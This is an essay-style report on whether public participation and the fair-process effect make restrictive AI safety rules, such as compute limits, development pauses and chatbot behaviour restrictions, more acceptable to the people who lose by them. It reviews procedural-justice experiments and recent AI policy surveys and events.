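# Does public participation make restrictive AI safety rules more acceptable?

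## What the question means and who loses when AI is restricted

Public participation means involving ordinary people in decisions that a government, or sometimes a company, could have made without them. One reason its advocates give is the fair process effect, social psychologists' term for people's tendency to react better to a decision, especially an unwelcome one, when the process that led to it seems fair. Restrictions on artificial intelligence seem like a good use for this effect, since each one takes something from somebody, such as a building permit from a data-centre company or an answer from a chatbot user. It is less clear whether the effect works there, because some of the parties a restriction hurts most are not people, and those who are may not be the ones who sit in citizens' assemblies.

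### What counts as participation and as acceptance

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines participation broadly in its *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes*, as every way in which people and organisations can take part in making policy or designing public services. The guidelines grade participation by depth. At the shallowest level, a government only informs the public. In a consultation, it frames an issue, supplies information, invites responses and reports back on the outcome. In what the guidelines call engagement, participants also help set the agenda and shape the options, though the authority often keeps the final decision.

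Four forms of participation matter most for AI. A public consultation invites comments on a proposal, usually from anyone who wants to comment. A mini-public is a randomly selected group of citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A large mini-public is called a citizens' assembly. Online input lets people submit views or rate other people's statements through a website, on its own or as part of one of the other forms. A referendum lets voters make the decision. The first three forms normally give people voice, meaning the chance to state their views before a decision, whether or not those views change it. Participation is tokenistic when it cannot affect the decision, or when the authority sets the results aside without giving reasons. An honoured recommendation is a mini-public's recommendation that the final decision follows.

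The OECD also distinguishes citizens from stakeholders, which are interested or affected parties such as companies, universities and campaign groups. The distinction matters for AI because the companies that build it take part as stakeholders, often with more expertise than the officials they deal with.

Acceptance also differs from agreement, compliance and perceived legitimacy. Suppose an engineer votes against a ban on data centres in her town, and the ban passes. She is a decision loser, someone whose preference the final decision went against. She may still be willing to live with the ban, which is acceptance. Compliance is about her behaviour, such as whether she helps her employer look for a loophole. Perceived legitimacy is her belief about whether the town had the right to make the rule and made it properly. She could comply because she fears a fine while thinking the ban is illegitimate,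 or she could believe the vote was proper and still fight the result.

Researchers sometimes measure acceptance and compliance together. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) asked subjects how willing they were "to accept and comply with the decision", on a scale from one to seven. This item combines acceptance with intended compliance, and it records only what people say they would do. It does not measure agreement, which the paper calls outcome favourability and defines as the degree to which a decision matches what a person wanted, whatever their reason for wanting it. For example, a driver may oppose a congestion tax out of concern for poorer people who have no alternative to the car. Similarly, someone who opposes a pause in AI development because it might delay a cancer drug is a loser in the same sense as someone who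 owns shares in an AI company.

Legitimacy here means a widespread belief, among people subject to power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes this definition from the political theorist David Beetham. Good performance alone does not produce that belief. Abiri's evidence is social media, where platforms greatly widened access to speech but still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the terms. People could likewise see a technically excellent limit on AI as something imposed on them by others.

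### Three kinds of restriction

A compute limit caps the computing power that developers may use to train or run AI, or the data centres that supply that power. Local bans on data centres are the bluntest version. Voters in California, Florida and Ohio approved five complete bans on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026).

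A pause is a temporary halt or slowdown in developing, releasing or using AI systems. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model in research on improving later ones.

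A behaviour restriction is a rule about what an AI model may say or do, including what it must refuse. Companies write most of these rules. Abiri points to the "constitutions" and guardrails that model providers set in advance, which shape what people around the world can get a model to say. Anthropic publishes one such constitution for its Claude models.

Voters made the rule in the first example, a company imposed the second on itself, and in the third a company makes rules for its users. Abiri doubts that better procedures can fully legitimize that last arrangement. Publishing rules, giving reasons and hearing appeals may improve how a firm uses its power without showing why it should have that power. Participation can more easily convince people that a rule was made properly than that the rule-maker had any right to make it.

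Whether people accept restrictions on AI behaviour is easy to confuse with whether they accept decisions made *by* AI, which a large literature measures using nearly the same vocabulary. In a British experiment reported in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023), people chose between systems for processing visa and parking-permit applications, each with a different mixture of software and human officials. More human involvement tended to raise acceptance, except that people preferred a smaller human role when officials had wide discretion over parking permits. Accuracy, transparency and a route of appeal raised both acceptance and perceived fairness. "Acceptance" in that experiment meant agreeing that AI was appropriate for the service, which is closer to agreement than to a loser's willingness to put up with a rule. The software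 also helped make the decisions, whereas people or institutions decide whether to impose a pause or a compute limit on AI. A finding that appeals make automated permit decisions more acceptable is therefore weak evidence on whether a hearing would reconcile anyone to a pause. The two questions overlap when a chatbot refuses a request, because the user encounters both a rule about AI and a decision by AI, and may not much care which one is causing the annoyance.

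### Three routes from participation to acceptance

Participation could make a restriction more acceptable in three ways, and the OECD's guidelines contain a version of each. It can change the rule, because citizens point out harms to particular communities that officials had overlooked. It can change opinions, because people learn about the problem and come to support what they had opposed. Or it can lead people to accept a result they still dislike, because they saw how the authority decided and feel it treated them with respect. Only the last is the fair process effect. The guidelines, which advise public officials, present all three as benefits without comparing them.

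Suppose 40 of 100 residents oppose a planned limit on data centres. The council convenes a citizens' assembly, which recommends an exemption for small sites, and that satisfies 10 of the opponents. The published evidence persuades another five. Opposition has fallen to 25, and the council could fairly call the assembly a success, but the exemption and the evidence explain the whole drop, without any fair process effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask the remaining 25 how willing they are to live with the limit, and compare their answers with those of similar opponents on whom a council had imposed the same limit without an assembly. The two groups' answers might differ greatly or not at all.

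So a before-and-after poll cannot isolate the effect. To do that, a researcher has to hold the rule constant, record what people want beforehand, and vary only the procedure. In their vignette experiments, in which subjects react to short descriptions of a decision, Esaiasson and colleagues first asked whether each person favoured a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. They then randomly varied who took the decision and, in most versions, which way it went. Comparing the outcome with each person's earlier answer showed who had won and who had lost. In their classroom experiments, where real money was at stake, they asked for preferences again after the class had debated, which helps distinguish people who changed their minds from people who accepted a decision they still opposed.

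The effect also depends on two links. The way a decision is made (the procedural arrangement) has to lead people to see the process as fairer (perceived procedural fairness), and that judgement has to raise acceptance. Even a scrupulously run consultation won't raise acceptance this way if the losers think the organisers rigged it. Esaiasson's separate work on how politicians respond to the public gives some reason to expect trouble at the first link. It found that listening and explaining did more for acceptance than giving in to majority opinion, provided that people believed the politicians had paid attention. Those who lost on the policy were the hardest to convince of this.

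The third route matters more for AI safety than for, say, the design of a park. Many safety rules fail if enough people win exemptions from them. A pause that exempts every company that objects is no longer a pause, so there is a limit to what changing the rule can achieve. Persuasion is also limited when people object because of money or national rivalry, since more information would not remove the objection. Some losers will therefore remain after the first two routes have been tried.

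### What citizens want

The typical citizen probably does not lose when AI is restricted, at least in rich democracies. The best comparative evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

They used a conjoint experiment, which infers what people value from their choices between packages of features. Each respondent saw two hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals could differ in purpose (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), in who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and in whether the rules would be national or international. The respondent picked one and then rated each from one to seven. Everyone did this nine times, three times each for AI in the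 workplace, in policing and in warfare, which gave 256,302 rated proposals. Because the features varied at random, a feature that appears more often in the chosen proposals must itself have made people more likely to choose them.

The purpose of a proposal mattered most to respondents. They chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56 times in 100 against 44, since every pair has one winner. They preferred government to firms, and international to national rules, by about three points each. The regression estimates vary considerably by country. They are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

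| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of seven, but barely distinguished between regulation for safety and regulation for innovation. They also favoured government authority and national rules more than respondents elsewhere. Support for regulating AI evidently doesn't imply support for restricting it. The gaps between support for the two kinds of regulation in China and India become statistically significant without the survey weights, which in India lean heavily on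 a small number of less-educated respondents, but they remain small. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms.

People hold these views less strongly than the 12 points may suggest. On the seven-point rating, a safety purpose added only about a fifth of a point, and even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint, so many respondents who preferred safety would apparently have tolerated the alternative. The preference was stronger among people who see AI as risky or unpredictable. It was weaker among what Lundgren and Tallberg call elites, people who combine high education and high income with a professional or managerial job. The safety gap among elites was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of those three attributes. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the people closest to decisions about AI may be less keen on safety rules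 than the public is.

The experiment did not mention a pause, a cap on computing power or a chatbot that refuses requests, and it did not say what people would have to give up for safety. Someone who picks "people's safety against AI harms" in a survey may still object when a rule closes a service they use every day. The experiment also did not measure whether people accept a decision once it is made, and it let them choose only between governments and firms as makers of the rules, leaving out citizens. Its results show who is likely to welcome restrictive rules in general, but not whether taking part would reconcile other people to them.

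Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which stresses innovation and self-regulation, fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans. If so, the decision losers in the United States at the end of 2025 were mostly people who wanted tighter rules, and a fair process could in principle have led them to accept lax ones.

### Who is left to lose

If majorities lean towards safety, the likely losers from restrictive rules are developers, their investors, people who rely heavily on AI, some workers, and states that fear falling behind. The evidence for each group is uneven.

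Developers have the clearest financial stake, but they could benefit from some restrictions and lose badly under others. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how, within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development, whose details they hoped to influence. Berkowitz suggests that volunteering may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The harsher alternative was Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which established firms bend regulation in their own favour. If that suspicion is right,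 the losing developers would be smaller rivals who had no part in the announcement.

The cost to investors is easier to see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which disappointed investors hoping for a very large share sale. According to Lotz, both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors.

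The case for counting heavy users and workers among those who lose rests more on inference than on measurement. A person whose income depends on a capable model loses when a rule delays the next model or makes the current one refuse requests, and an electrician may lose a contract when a town bans data centres. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between occupation and general support for regulating AI, but their occupational groups were broad (one was "manual") and could easily hide a trade that a particular restriction would hit hard.

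States face a problem similar to the developers'. In the essay that set off the September announcements, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed down more, he thought, those projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. A government that believes this will treat a pause as a loss even if its citizens want one.

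### From citizens to firms and governments

Most of these losers are organisations, but nearly all the research on fair procedures concerns individuals. Esaiasson and colleagues list the explanations researchers have offered for why procedures matter: a fair hearing shows people that the authorities respect them, shows that decision-makers deserve trust, and helps people judge an outcome they are unsure about. The first explanation, at least, concerns a person's sense of standing in a group. An executive may have such feelings, but a board of directors answers to shareholders, who will ask what the rule costs. The stakes for these organisations are also far larger than in the Swedish classroom experiments, where each class was deciding what to do with about $290.

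A developer that accepts a pause may lose its market to one that does not, so its willingness to pause depends heavily on whether its rivals are bound too. A survey of citizens does not capture this condition, because a resident who accepts a local ban gives up roughly the same thing whatever the next town does. Enforcement might assure a developer that its rivals are bound, but even a perfectly fair hearing does not. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to states, because a foreign government has no seat in another country's citizens' assembly and no reason to feel that the process respected it.

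Companies also usually have a say already, since they sit on advisory bodies and can lobby or go to court. A citizens' assembly gives a hearing to people who had little say before, which companies may see as reducing their own influence. An assembly could plausibly make the process seem fairer to the public but less fair to the industry.

Citizens' acceptance might still constrain firms indirectly. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that public preferences affect which rules elected officials can credibly pursue. If participation led the minority of citizens who dislike a restriction to accept it, a company campaigning for its repeal would find fewer allies, and the rule might last longer even if no developer accepted it.

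## How a fair process softens an unwelcome outcome

Participation can make people more willing to accept a restriction they dislike only if they care how an authority decides, apart from what they get. Social psychologists began using mock trials to test this in the early 1970s. They found that process does matter, but they disagreed about why. A hearing that cannot change a rule could still make the rule more acceptable if people value being heard as a sign of respect, but not if they value it only because it helps them win.

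### Control over the case

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared two ways of running a trial. In an adversary procedure, each side has its own lawyer, who presents evidence for that side. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge or a court-appointed investigator gathers the evidence. For one experiment in their book *Procedural Justice* (1975), they put students through a mock case of illegal business espionage. According to Diamond and Zeisel's (1977) review of the book, the researchers led some students to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, tried them under one of the two procedures, and then gave a verdict. Both the students on trial and the observers preferred the adversary procedure.

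A later experiment from the same group made losing more galling because the participants knew they were innocent. In *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts*, Lind, Kurtz and colleagues (1980) convinced 111 male undergraduates that they faced a charge, then told some after the trial that they had lost and others that they had won. The type of trial affected the men's view of the verdict as well as their view of the trial. Those who had an adversary trial rated the verdict as fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased.

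Thibaut and Walker explained such findings by distinguishing control over the decision from control over the process, which in a trial mostly means control over the evidence the judge hears. People in a dispute will often give up control over the decision. In one of the book's experiments, participants wanted a third party to have more control when they were competing with each other, when time was short, or when there was a standard way of resolving the dispute. But people still want to control the evidence. On this account, they value this voice in the process because it is their only remaining way to influence the result.

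Some of the evidence fits this account well. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) report in *Procedure* that people with strong evidence favoured a powerful third party more than people with weak evidence did, as self-interest would suggest, although both groups liked the adversary procedure best. Thibaut and Walker also tested features of the adversary procedure separately. Participants became more satisfied, by about the same amount each time, when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer served the client and not the court, and when the client chose the lawyer. Observers responded only to the number of lawyers, perhaps because they had nothing at stake and so did not need a loyal lawyer. Another result fits the account badly. Thibaut and Walker expected an active judge to weaken participants' sense of control, but the judge's activity made no difference to how just participants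 thought the trial was.

Diamond and Zeisel doubted that college students could stand in for adult citizens. They also thought the experiments exaggerated the difference between the two legal systems, since lawyers in continental Europe suggest evidence and question witnesses too. But students in England, France and Germany shared the American preference for adversary trials. Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) note that these early comparisons found only minor national differences but covered only Western countries. The experiments are good evidence that people want a chance to put their case, but weaker evidence about how much of a chance is enough.

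### Being heard as a sign of respect

E. Allan Lind, who had worked on the trial experiments, and the psychologist Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). According to their group value theory, people get part of their identity and self-esteem from the groups they belong to. They judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. Someone whom the council hears politely, for example, learns that the town thinks their views count. People would therefore care about a fair process whether or not it improved their chances of getting the outcome they wanted.

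The two theories make different predictions about a hearing that comes too late to affect the decision. If only control counts, people should find the procedure no fairer than one without a hearing. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task for which the experimenter would set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke after the goal was set still judged it fairer than those who never spoke.

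Both theories therefore seem to be partly right. The difference between speaking before and speaking after suggests that people value a chance of influence, and the difference between speaking after and not speaking suggests that they also value being heard. A statistical analysis supported this, since the students' sense of control accounted for some of the benefit of voice, but not all of it. Giving the students relevant information about the task also raised fairness ratings.

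This experiment mainly measured how fair the students thought the procedure was, which is only the first step from procedure to acceptance. It therefore does not prove that voice increases acceptance even when it cannot influence the decision, though it is sometimes cited as if it did. The students also had only a small task at stake and no particular reason to distrust the experimenter. People who have lost something more important may become frustrated when they find that their input had no effect.

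Group value theory also implies that a fair process should have less effect on people who do not care about belonging to the group, because the group's respect means less to them. Correlational studies reviewed in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) fit this prediction. Among people who did not identify with the group that an authority represented, acceptance was linked less strongly to perceived fairness and more strongly to the outcome.

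### A shortcut for judging authorities

Accepting someone else's decision is risky because the decision-maker may be incompetent or may be exploiting those who obey. People usually cannot inspect an official's motives and may not know enough to judge the decision, but they can often see how the official made it. According to fairness heuristic theory, which Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos helped develop, people use the fairness of the process as a substitute for the knowledge they lack. If the authority listened and applied its rules consistently, they infer that going along with the decision is probably safe.

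This is compatible with either of the earlier theories. In a review of research on fairness at work, Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) treat it as an account of how people judge fairness, and treat control and standing as explanations of why they care about fairness. A person might use the same shortcut whether they were worried about losing money or losing respect.

The theory predicts that process matters most when people do not know whether to trust the authority. Van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind found this in two experiments reported in *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?* (1998). Voice improved participants' reactions to a decision when they knew nothing about the authority's trustworthiness. It made much less difference when they already knew whether the authority was trustworthy.

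### Why process matters more to losers

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples, including litigants, laid-off workers and students in laboratories. Most commonly, a fair process improved people's reactions more when the outcome was bad, and the outcome affected their reactions more when the process was unfair.

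Suppose residents rate how willing they are to accept their town's decision about data centres, on a scale from one to seven. The scores below are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Effect of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair process | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Fair process | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Effect of fairness | 2.0 | 0.5 | |

A fair process adds two points among losers and half a point among winners. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 1.5 points, and subtracting the two effects in the right-hand column gives the same number. A fair process halves the gap in contentment between winners and losers, but the losers are still less content.

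The pattern could be an artefact if winners' scores were already too high for fairness to raise them. LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, had 99 male undergraduates play company presidents on trial. On one measure with a maximum of nine, winners under the unfair procedure averaged 8.83 and losers averaged 1.45, so only the losers had much room to improve. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld point out that the interaction also appeared on other measures in the same experiment, where winners' scores under the unfair procedure were as low as 5.25.

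The number 45 should be interpreted cautiously, because Brockner and Wiesenfeld's main table lists only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure. One of those studies, on workers whom supervisors had disciplined, tested 18 possible interactions and found five. A footnote gives examples of other studies that found no interaction on their main measures, or found the opposite. These include the experiment with the falsely accused undergraduates, in which the procedure and the verdict mostly had separate effects. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also give no average effect size. They did not carry out a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different things, from theft to trust in management. The pattern is common, but we can't tell from the review how often researchers who look for it find it.

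A workplace smoking ban is the closest case in the review to a restrictive safety rule. Jerald Greenberg studied 732 clerical employees of a financial company that had introduced one. The more an employee smoked, the worse the outcome was for them. Thorough information about the ban and sensitive treatment by the company did more to improve the reactions of heavy smokers than those of other employees. However, Greenberg studied fairness as explanation and courtesy, not as voice. His measure of acceptance was also broader than willingness to live with the rule, because it combined commitment to the company, plans to leave and the perceived fairness of the ban. Other studies in the review measured acceptance more directly. They asked students in Germany, Hong Kong and the United States about accepting a third party's decision in a dispute, and in all three samples a fair process made more difference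 when the outcome was unfavorable.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest that losing makes people attend to process because bad or unexpected events make them look for an explanation, and the process offers one. Each theory of why fairness matters can then explain why a fair process softens the outcome. An employee whose pay the company freezes after a fair process may expect to do better next time, which is the self-interested reason, or may feel that the company still values them. The psychologist Robert Folger offered another reason, which is that people resent a bad outcome most when they can easily imagine that a proper procedure would have produced a better one.

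*Procedural fairness, outcome favorability, and judgments of an authority's responsibility* (Brockner, Fishman and colleagues, 2007) tested a version of Folger's idea in three studies. In the first, 74 students imagined a performance review that ended in a poor, average or excellent pay rise. Their boss had either observed their work closely and judged everyone by the same standards, or had done neither. Across the three studies, people held an authority more responsible for a bad outcome when its process was unfair. In two of them, this helped explain why people reacted worse to the outcome. A fair process may therefore work partly by making people blame the decision-maker less.

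Students in the same experiment were given explicit descriptions of whether the boss's procedure was fair, and on average they rated the fair procedure 4.98 out of seven for fairness and the unfair one 2.45. But students who imagined a poor pay rise thought the procedure less fair, even though the size of the rise had no bearing on how the boss had evaluated anyone. So people who lose benefit most from believing that a process was fair, but are also the least inclined to believe it.

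### When the effect weakens or reverses

Ståhl and colleagues studied how people respond when they expect bias from an outgroup authority, meaning a decision-maker from a group they don't belong to. In the first experiment, 128 students at the University of Skövde in Sweden imagined working in a company's Blue department and wanting to lead a project. A manager from the Red department would choose between them and a Red employee. In some versions of the scenario, coworkers said the manager often favoured Red employees, and in others they said the manager never did. The manager then either let both candidates argue their case or did not, and chose one of them to lead the project.

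In the second experiment, another 128 students experienced a decision instead of imagining one. Each worked on a counting task at a computer and believed that a supervisor would give a bonus prize either to them or to a second worker. The researchers told each student that the supervisor shared a style of thinking with the second worker but not with the student. They also showed the student invented ratings, supposedly from earlier participants, that portrayed the supervisor as either unbiased or biased against people who thought like the student. The supervisor then either asked for the student's opinion on who should get the prize or said it was of no interest. The table gives average scores on seven-point scales, with winners and losers combined.

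| Measure and authority's reputation | No voice | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, unbiased authority | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Acceptance, biased authority | 6.44 | 6.00 |
| Intention to protest, unbiased authority | 4.36 | 2.95 |
| Intention to protest, biased authority | 3.83 | 3.63 |

Giving people a voice raised acceptance and reduced the intention to protest when the authority had a reputation for being unbiased. When it had a reputation for bias, neither difference was statistically significant, and acceptance was, if anything, lower among people who had a voice. In the second experiment, having a voice made students more satisfied with how the supervisor had treated them only if they thought the supervisor was unbiased. This satisfaction accounted for the difference in their intention to protest. Students apparently did not feel well treated by someone who asked for their opinion but was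 likely to ignore it.

The protest result may overstate what an ordinary hearing can achieve. The students without voice were told that the supervisor was not interested in their opinion, which is ruder than not asking, so some of the 1.41-point difference may come from the insult. Ståhl and colleagues found no sign in this experiment that voice helped losers more than winners. In the first experiment, voice improved people's opinion of the manager regardless of the manager's reputation. An authority can evidently gain respect by listening without making anyone more willing to accept its decision.

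These results seem to conflict with the fairness heuristic experiments, where voice mattered less to people who knew that an authority was trustworthy. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of participants differed in how suspicious they were at the start. People with no particular suspicion can use voice to settle their doubts, and they need it less if they already know the authority is trustworthy. Those facing an outsider tend to expect bias, so they need some reassurance before voice matters to them.

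General distrust has a different effect from a reputation for bias. Across three studies, *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship* (Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues, 2015) found the familiar interaction among people who trusted an authority, who reacted especially badly if both the process and the outcome were unfair. When trust was low, people instead reacted especially well if both were fair. Bianchi and colleagues explain this by expectations. People who trust an authority expect good treatment, and either a fair process or a good outcome is enough to preserve that belief. People who distrust it expect bad treatment, and it takes both to change their expectation.

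Suppose the invented residents distrust the town council. Losers might score 2.5 after an unfair process and 3.0 after a fair one, while winners score 3.5 and 5.5. Fairness then adds half a point for losers and two points for winners, the reverse of the earlier table. If there are as many winners as losers, the average gain is 1.25 points, the same as before. A council that looked only at the average would think the hearing had worked equally well in both cases, although under distrust it had mostly pleased people who already had what they wanted.

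A fair process can also make losing worse. Van den Bos, Bruins and colleagues (1999), in *Sometimes Unfair Procedures Have Nice Aspects*, told participants that their performance on a task would decide their rank in a simulated organisation. When participants felt that the organisation was strongly evaluating them, those with bad results reacted more negatively after an accurate procedure than after an inaccurate one. People can blame a low rank on an unfair procedure, but if the procedure was accurate, they probably deserved it. A fair process can also reduce self-confidence. In an experiment by Stephen Gilliland, described in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, 270 undergraduates were candidates for a real temporary job, and those who were rejected had less faith in their own ability if the selection test had been relevant to the work.

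This reversal probably matters less for public policy than for exams and job applications. A resident who loses a vote on data centres learns that her neighbours disagree with her, which doesn't reflect badly on her.

### AI companies and distrusted governments

None of these experiments concerned AI, so any prediction about it is an inference from students, defendants and employees. A company might, for example, ask its users what its chatbot should refuse to discuss. Users who know little about the company would learn the most from being consulted, and the fairness heuristic suggests that a good process could make them more willing to put up with a refusal. Users who expect the company to put its revenue first are more like the employees in the Blue department. Ståhl and colleagues' results suggest that voice would do little to make these users accept a refusal, even if it improved their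 opinion of the company. The company's respect would also probably mean less to users than a town's or a country's, because most customers do not think of themselves as belonging to the company.

A government has an advantage here because citizens belong to the country it governs. But that advantage shrinks among people who feel the government represents somebody else, and distrust adds the problem that Bianchi and colleagues identified. If a distrusted government held hearings before limiting computing power, the hearings might mainly increase satisfaction among people who already wanted the limit.

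Ståhl and colleagues advise authorities to provide explicit and truthful evidence that they are unbiased. This was easy in the laboratory, where the researchers could tell participants what other people thought of the supervisor. A government or company cannot vouch for itself in the same way, because people who distrust it will also distrust its assurances. Someone else would probably have to vouch for it, such as an independent organiser who controls who takes part and what evidence they hear, and the losing side would still have to trust that organiser.

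The effect of a fair process may also depend on the kind of disagreement. In a 1978 article, Thibaut and Walker separated disputes about facts, where the aim is truth, from disputes about who should get what, where the aim is justice. They thought that the disputing parties should control the evidence only in the second kind. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested these ideas in three experiments, and the last suggests that people see a tribunal as more legitimate when its procedure suits the dispute. Decisions about AI usually involve both kinds. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a question of fact, and people may care more about having competent investigators answer it than about being heard. A chance to speak is more likely to help when the dispute is over who should bear the burden of delaying the model.

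Losing a policy decision seldom reflects on the loser, but developers could be another exception. Suppose a regulator blocks a new model because it failed a safety evaluation. If the evaluation was careless, the engineers can blame the regulator, but if it was thorough, they have to consider that they may have built something dangerous. By van den Bos and colleagues' reasoning, they might resent the thorough evaluation more. The regulator should still prefer it because it is more likely to be accurate.

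## How large the effect is for public policy

Early research on fair procedures mostly looked at people whom an authority dealt with individually, such as defendants and employees. A restriction on AI applies to everybody at once, and most of the people it affects never meet whoever decided it. Experiments on public policy suggest that in such cases a fairer procedure raises acceptance only slightly, and people care far more about whether they got the result they wanted. Fair procedures may improve the authority's reputation more than they increase acceptance of its decisions.

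### One person's case and everyone's rule

Esaiasson and colleagues distinguish decisions about individuals, such as refusing a building permit, from policy decisions, such as raising a tax. A permit applicant can talk to the official in charge, who may be polite or dismissive, and her arguments might settle the case. A hearing on a tax gives each of millions of taxpayers much less influence, and it is weaker evidence that the authorities respect any one of them. Both of the main explanations for the value of voice therefore predict a smaller effect for policy decisions.

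Most people can take part in national policy only through representatives, but this may still make rules more acceptable to them. *Effects of Voice and Similarity on Procedural Fairness and Trust* suggests that people see a procedure as fairer, and accept its result more readily, when representatives convey citizens' views.

A policy's outcome also affects a whole group, which seems to change how people weigh it. In three studies, Leung, Tong and Lind (2007), in *Realpolitik versus fair process*, found that people endorsed a decision about their group mainly based on whether the outcome was good for the group. The perceived fairness of the procedure mattered less, whereas studies of decisions about individuals usually find the opposite. People who identified strongly with the group gave the outcome even more weight and the procedure even less. This is hard to reconcile with group value theory,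 since committed members should most want the group's respect. Perhaps they also care most about what happens to the group. Someone strongly attached to their country, for instance, may judge a pause in AI development mainly by whether the country would fall behind.

There is also less evidence about policy than about elections. Remcho notes in *Determinants of Citizens' Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions* that researchers have studied losers' willingness to accept a result mostly in elections.

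### Tyler's case for fair lawmaking

Tom Tyler, who helped develop group value theory, argued that fair procedures can sustain support even for a remote national government. Research on the US Supreme Court had produced conflicting results. Jeffery Mondak, for example, varied the fairness of the Court's procedures in an experiment and found no effect on its legitimacy. Tyler studied Congress instead in *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), using two experiments and a survey among adults in the San Francisco Bay Area.

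In the first experiment, interviewers telephoned 502 people and asked them to imagine that a congressional committee was considering federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions. Tyler randomly varied three features of the story. The committee either represented all points of view or leaned heavily to one side. It either held hearings where everyone could speak or met behind closed doors. It recommended either ending the aid or allowing it. People had already given their own opinion, so Tyler knew who disagreed with the recommendation. The second experiment used the same design with another 502 people, but the committee was considering job training for African Americans.

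In both experiments, people thought the process was fairer if the committee was balanced and if the hearings were open. Both features also made them more willing to vote for a member of Congress who supported the committee's decision. Tyler concluded that politicians who decide fairly are partly protected from the anger that an unpopular policy provokes.

Open hearings affected people's ratings of fairness more than the recommendation did, but the recommendation had much more influence on how they would vote. Agreement with the outcome accounted for about five times as much of the variation in voting intentions as the two procedural features combined in the abortion experiment, and about twice as much in the job-training experiment. Tyler warns against exaggerating the influence of procedure and calls agreement with the outcome the primary influence. Brockner and Wiesenfeld had often found,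 in workplaces and laboratories, that procedure affects losers more than winners, but Tyler found no significant sign of this in voting intentions.

For the survey, Tyler asked the participants in the second experiment about the real Congress. The belief that Congress is neutral, meaning honest, well informed and even-handed, was the best predictor of support for Congress and of feeling obliged to obey its laws. Voice, meaning the belief that ordinary citizens can present their views to Congress and influence it, predicted almost no difference in support once Tyler accounted for participants' other beliefs. When he added trust and respect for citizens' rights to the analysis, voice was associated with a slightly weaker sense of obligation.

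Some of the link with neutrality may come from the wording of the questions. The neutrality items were about whether Congress is generally honest in making decisions, and the support items were about whether many of its members are dishonest. Anyone with a low opinion of Congress would give unfavorable answers to both, whatever they knew about its procedures. The two experiments avoid this problem, so they are better evidence.

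People largely agreed on what makes a procedure fair. The weight they gave to neutrality, voice and the other elements did not differ significantly by race, gender, education, income, age or ideology. So a government could, in principle, design one procedure that most groups would recognise as fair.

### Two paths to acceptance

Esaiasson and colleagues doubted that governments could win much acceptance this way. They point out that researchers often use the word "procedure" both for how an authority decides and for how fair people think the process was, although the authority controls only how it decides. Their model keeps these apart and has four causal paths:

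- A runs from the procedural arrangement to perceived procedural fairness.
- B runs from perceived procedural fairness to decision acceptance.
- C runs from outcome favourability to perceived procedural fairness.
- D runs from outcome favourability straight to decision acceptance.

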